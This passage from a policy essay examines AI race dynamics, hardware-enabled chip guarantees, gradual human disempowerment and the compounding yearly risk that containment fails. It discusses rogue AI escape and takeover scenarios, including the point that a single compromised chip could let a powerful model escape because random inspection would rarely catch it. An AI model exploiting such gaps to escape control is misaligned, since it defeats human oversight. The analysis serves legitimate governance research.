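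Even with the revised numbers, holding back is never better than racing if the rival's choice is fixed. It is equally good when the rival holds back and worse when the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose racing makes the rival certain to race too, which gives the state 1. If it holds back and the rival races with probability q, it can expect

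3(1 − q),

which is more than 1 as long as q is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs means much, not the exact numbers. But the calculation suggests that a state needn't trust its rival very far for restraint to make sense, provided the rival really does respond to it.

China might respond, since Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it is racing the United States to superintelligence. They say much of the talk of a race comes from Americans, including technology companies that would gain from looser regulation. They suggest that the United States share what it learns about alignment with its rivals, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing these findings may be the easiest way to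 increase the share of the world's AI that is on humanity's side.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds in its model that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two rival states are level in the race, so the balance that protects each from domination also gives both the strongest reason to hurry. In one version of the model, both states would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each is afraid to pause while the other continues, so they need some way to check on each other.

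### Hardware guarantees

Rivals might be able to check on each other through their chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe an AI chip with a small "guarantee processor" attached, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and commit it to following certain rules in future. For example, two states could set their chips to block any training run above an agreed size, which would keep either from getting ahead without requiring them to trust each other's word.

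Each side would worry that the other had built a backdoor into the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rivals could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could make its own processor to the same specifications, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent, which Aarne and Petrie consider bearable. Other countries could trust such a chip too if they were confident that the two blocs would not collude. A small country would have reason to doubt this, because both blocs would gain from keeping everyone else behind.

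Inspectors would also have to test finished chips. If they examine one chip in a thousand at random, a state that slips 1,000 compromised chips into the supply has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one that slips in 10,000 is almost certain to be caught. But a single compromised chip has only a 0.1 percent chance of detection, and Aarne and Petrie say one may be enough to get a powerful model out of the system. Hardware guarantees would therefore be much better at stopping a state from secretly racing ahead than at stopping a model from escaping.

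Older chips without the mechanism would remain in use for years, but their share of the world's compute would shrink. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had a guarantee processor, chips made before the change would supply at most 16 percent of the total after two years and about 6 percent after three. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips far more easily than those already sold, because new chips come from only a few factories.

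Barnett suggests that if states stopped trusting the mechanism, they could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would preserve the balance of power between states, but, as the players in the Washington exercise found, it would also switch off the AI they needed against a rogue AI.

Whoever writes the rules for the chips would have enormous power. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several parties, or a supermajority of members, to approve any change to the rules. This would build broad political control into the hardware, where a dictator in one country could not easily overturn it. But if one state can veto any change, the members may be unable to respond quickly to a new kind of rogue AI.

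### Gradual disempowerment

States and firms could stay stronger than any rogue AI while the people in them lost their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a takeover. People influence a society by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because it needs them to run. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases may count for less too.

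For example, a government funded by income tax has good reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If nine-tenths of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have much less reason to care whether people had jobs. A government with automated police would also have less to fear from a general strike. The country might look more powerful than ever, and the defenders could satisfy D > kA by a wide margin.

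Kulveit and colleagues think humans would lose influence mainly because machines would outcompete them in nearly every role, even as companions, so nobody would have to plot anything. Losses in one area would also lead to losses in others. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which could then shift to favor still more automation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss could become effectively irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of an "erosion of control".

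Having several independent powers is a good protection against tyranny, but it could also speed up the transfer of decisions to AI. A general who waits for human approval may lose to one who lets AI decide, and the same is true of companies. Two evenly matched states might therefore hand over decisions faster than a state without rivals. A world government could keep slow human officials in charge, but if those officials abused their position, people would have no outside power to help them.

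The best reply is that a gradual process gives people time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress might stall or meet political resistance. Voters who lose their jobs can still elect a government that taxes AI companies and reserves important posts for humans. AI could also help people govern themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can already improve political deliberation.

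This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks disempowerment is inevitable. But each step may look worthwhile by itself, as when a hospital replaces its night staff with an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Voters may see no reason to object until they have lost most of their leverage, and Barnett rates dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Voters would be most likely to keep their influence if they insisted on it while governments still needed their work and taxes.

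### One percent a year

Containment has no natural end date, so even a small yearly risk of failure becomes large. If the chance of failure is 1 percent a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰,

or about 39 percent. Failure here could mean a rogue AI that wins, a war between the defenders or a permanent dictatorship. The total depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls over time:

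| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 87 percent |
| Starts at 1 percent, halves every 20 years | 8 percent | 22 percent | 25 percent |
| Starts at 1 percent, halves every 10 years | 7 percent | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| Stays at 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 18 percent |

A yearly risk that starts at 1 percent and halves every decade adds up to only about 14 percent over any length of time. A steady yearly risk of 0.1 percent is much lower at first but adds up to more after 200 years. Rendall and colleagues say that societies act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever, although it is statistically almost certain to fail in the long run. Failure is almost certain if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough.

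Some defenses, such as air filters and software fixes, would reduce the risk more or less permanently. Alignment research could have a similar effect if its results also worked for later systems. Inspections could too, if they gave rival states less reason to fear each other.

Other changes increase the risk. Each new generation of AI could be misaligned in a new way, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that developers who align the first human-level AI may still fail with a later one. Cheaper training would give more people the means to build a dangerous model. A government that has seen no rogue AI for thirty years might also become complacent and cut the budget for finding them.

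Whether slower AI development is safer also depends on the source of the risk. If most of the danger comes from building each new generation of AI, a slower pace gives developers more time to get each one right. But if most of it comes from a tense standoff between armed rivals, every extra year adds risk. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. A standoff with a 1 percent risk of failure each year would have about a 10 percent chance of failing if states took a decade to replace it, and about a 26 percent chance if they took thirty years.
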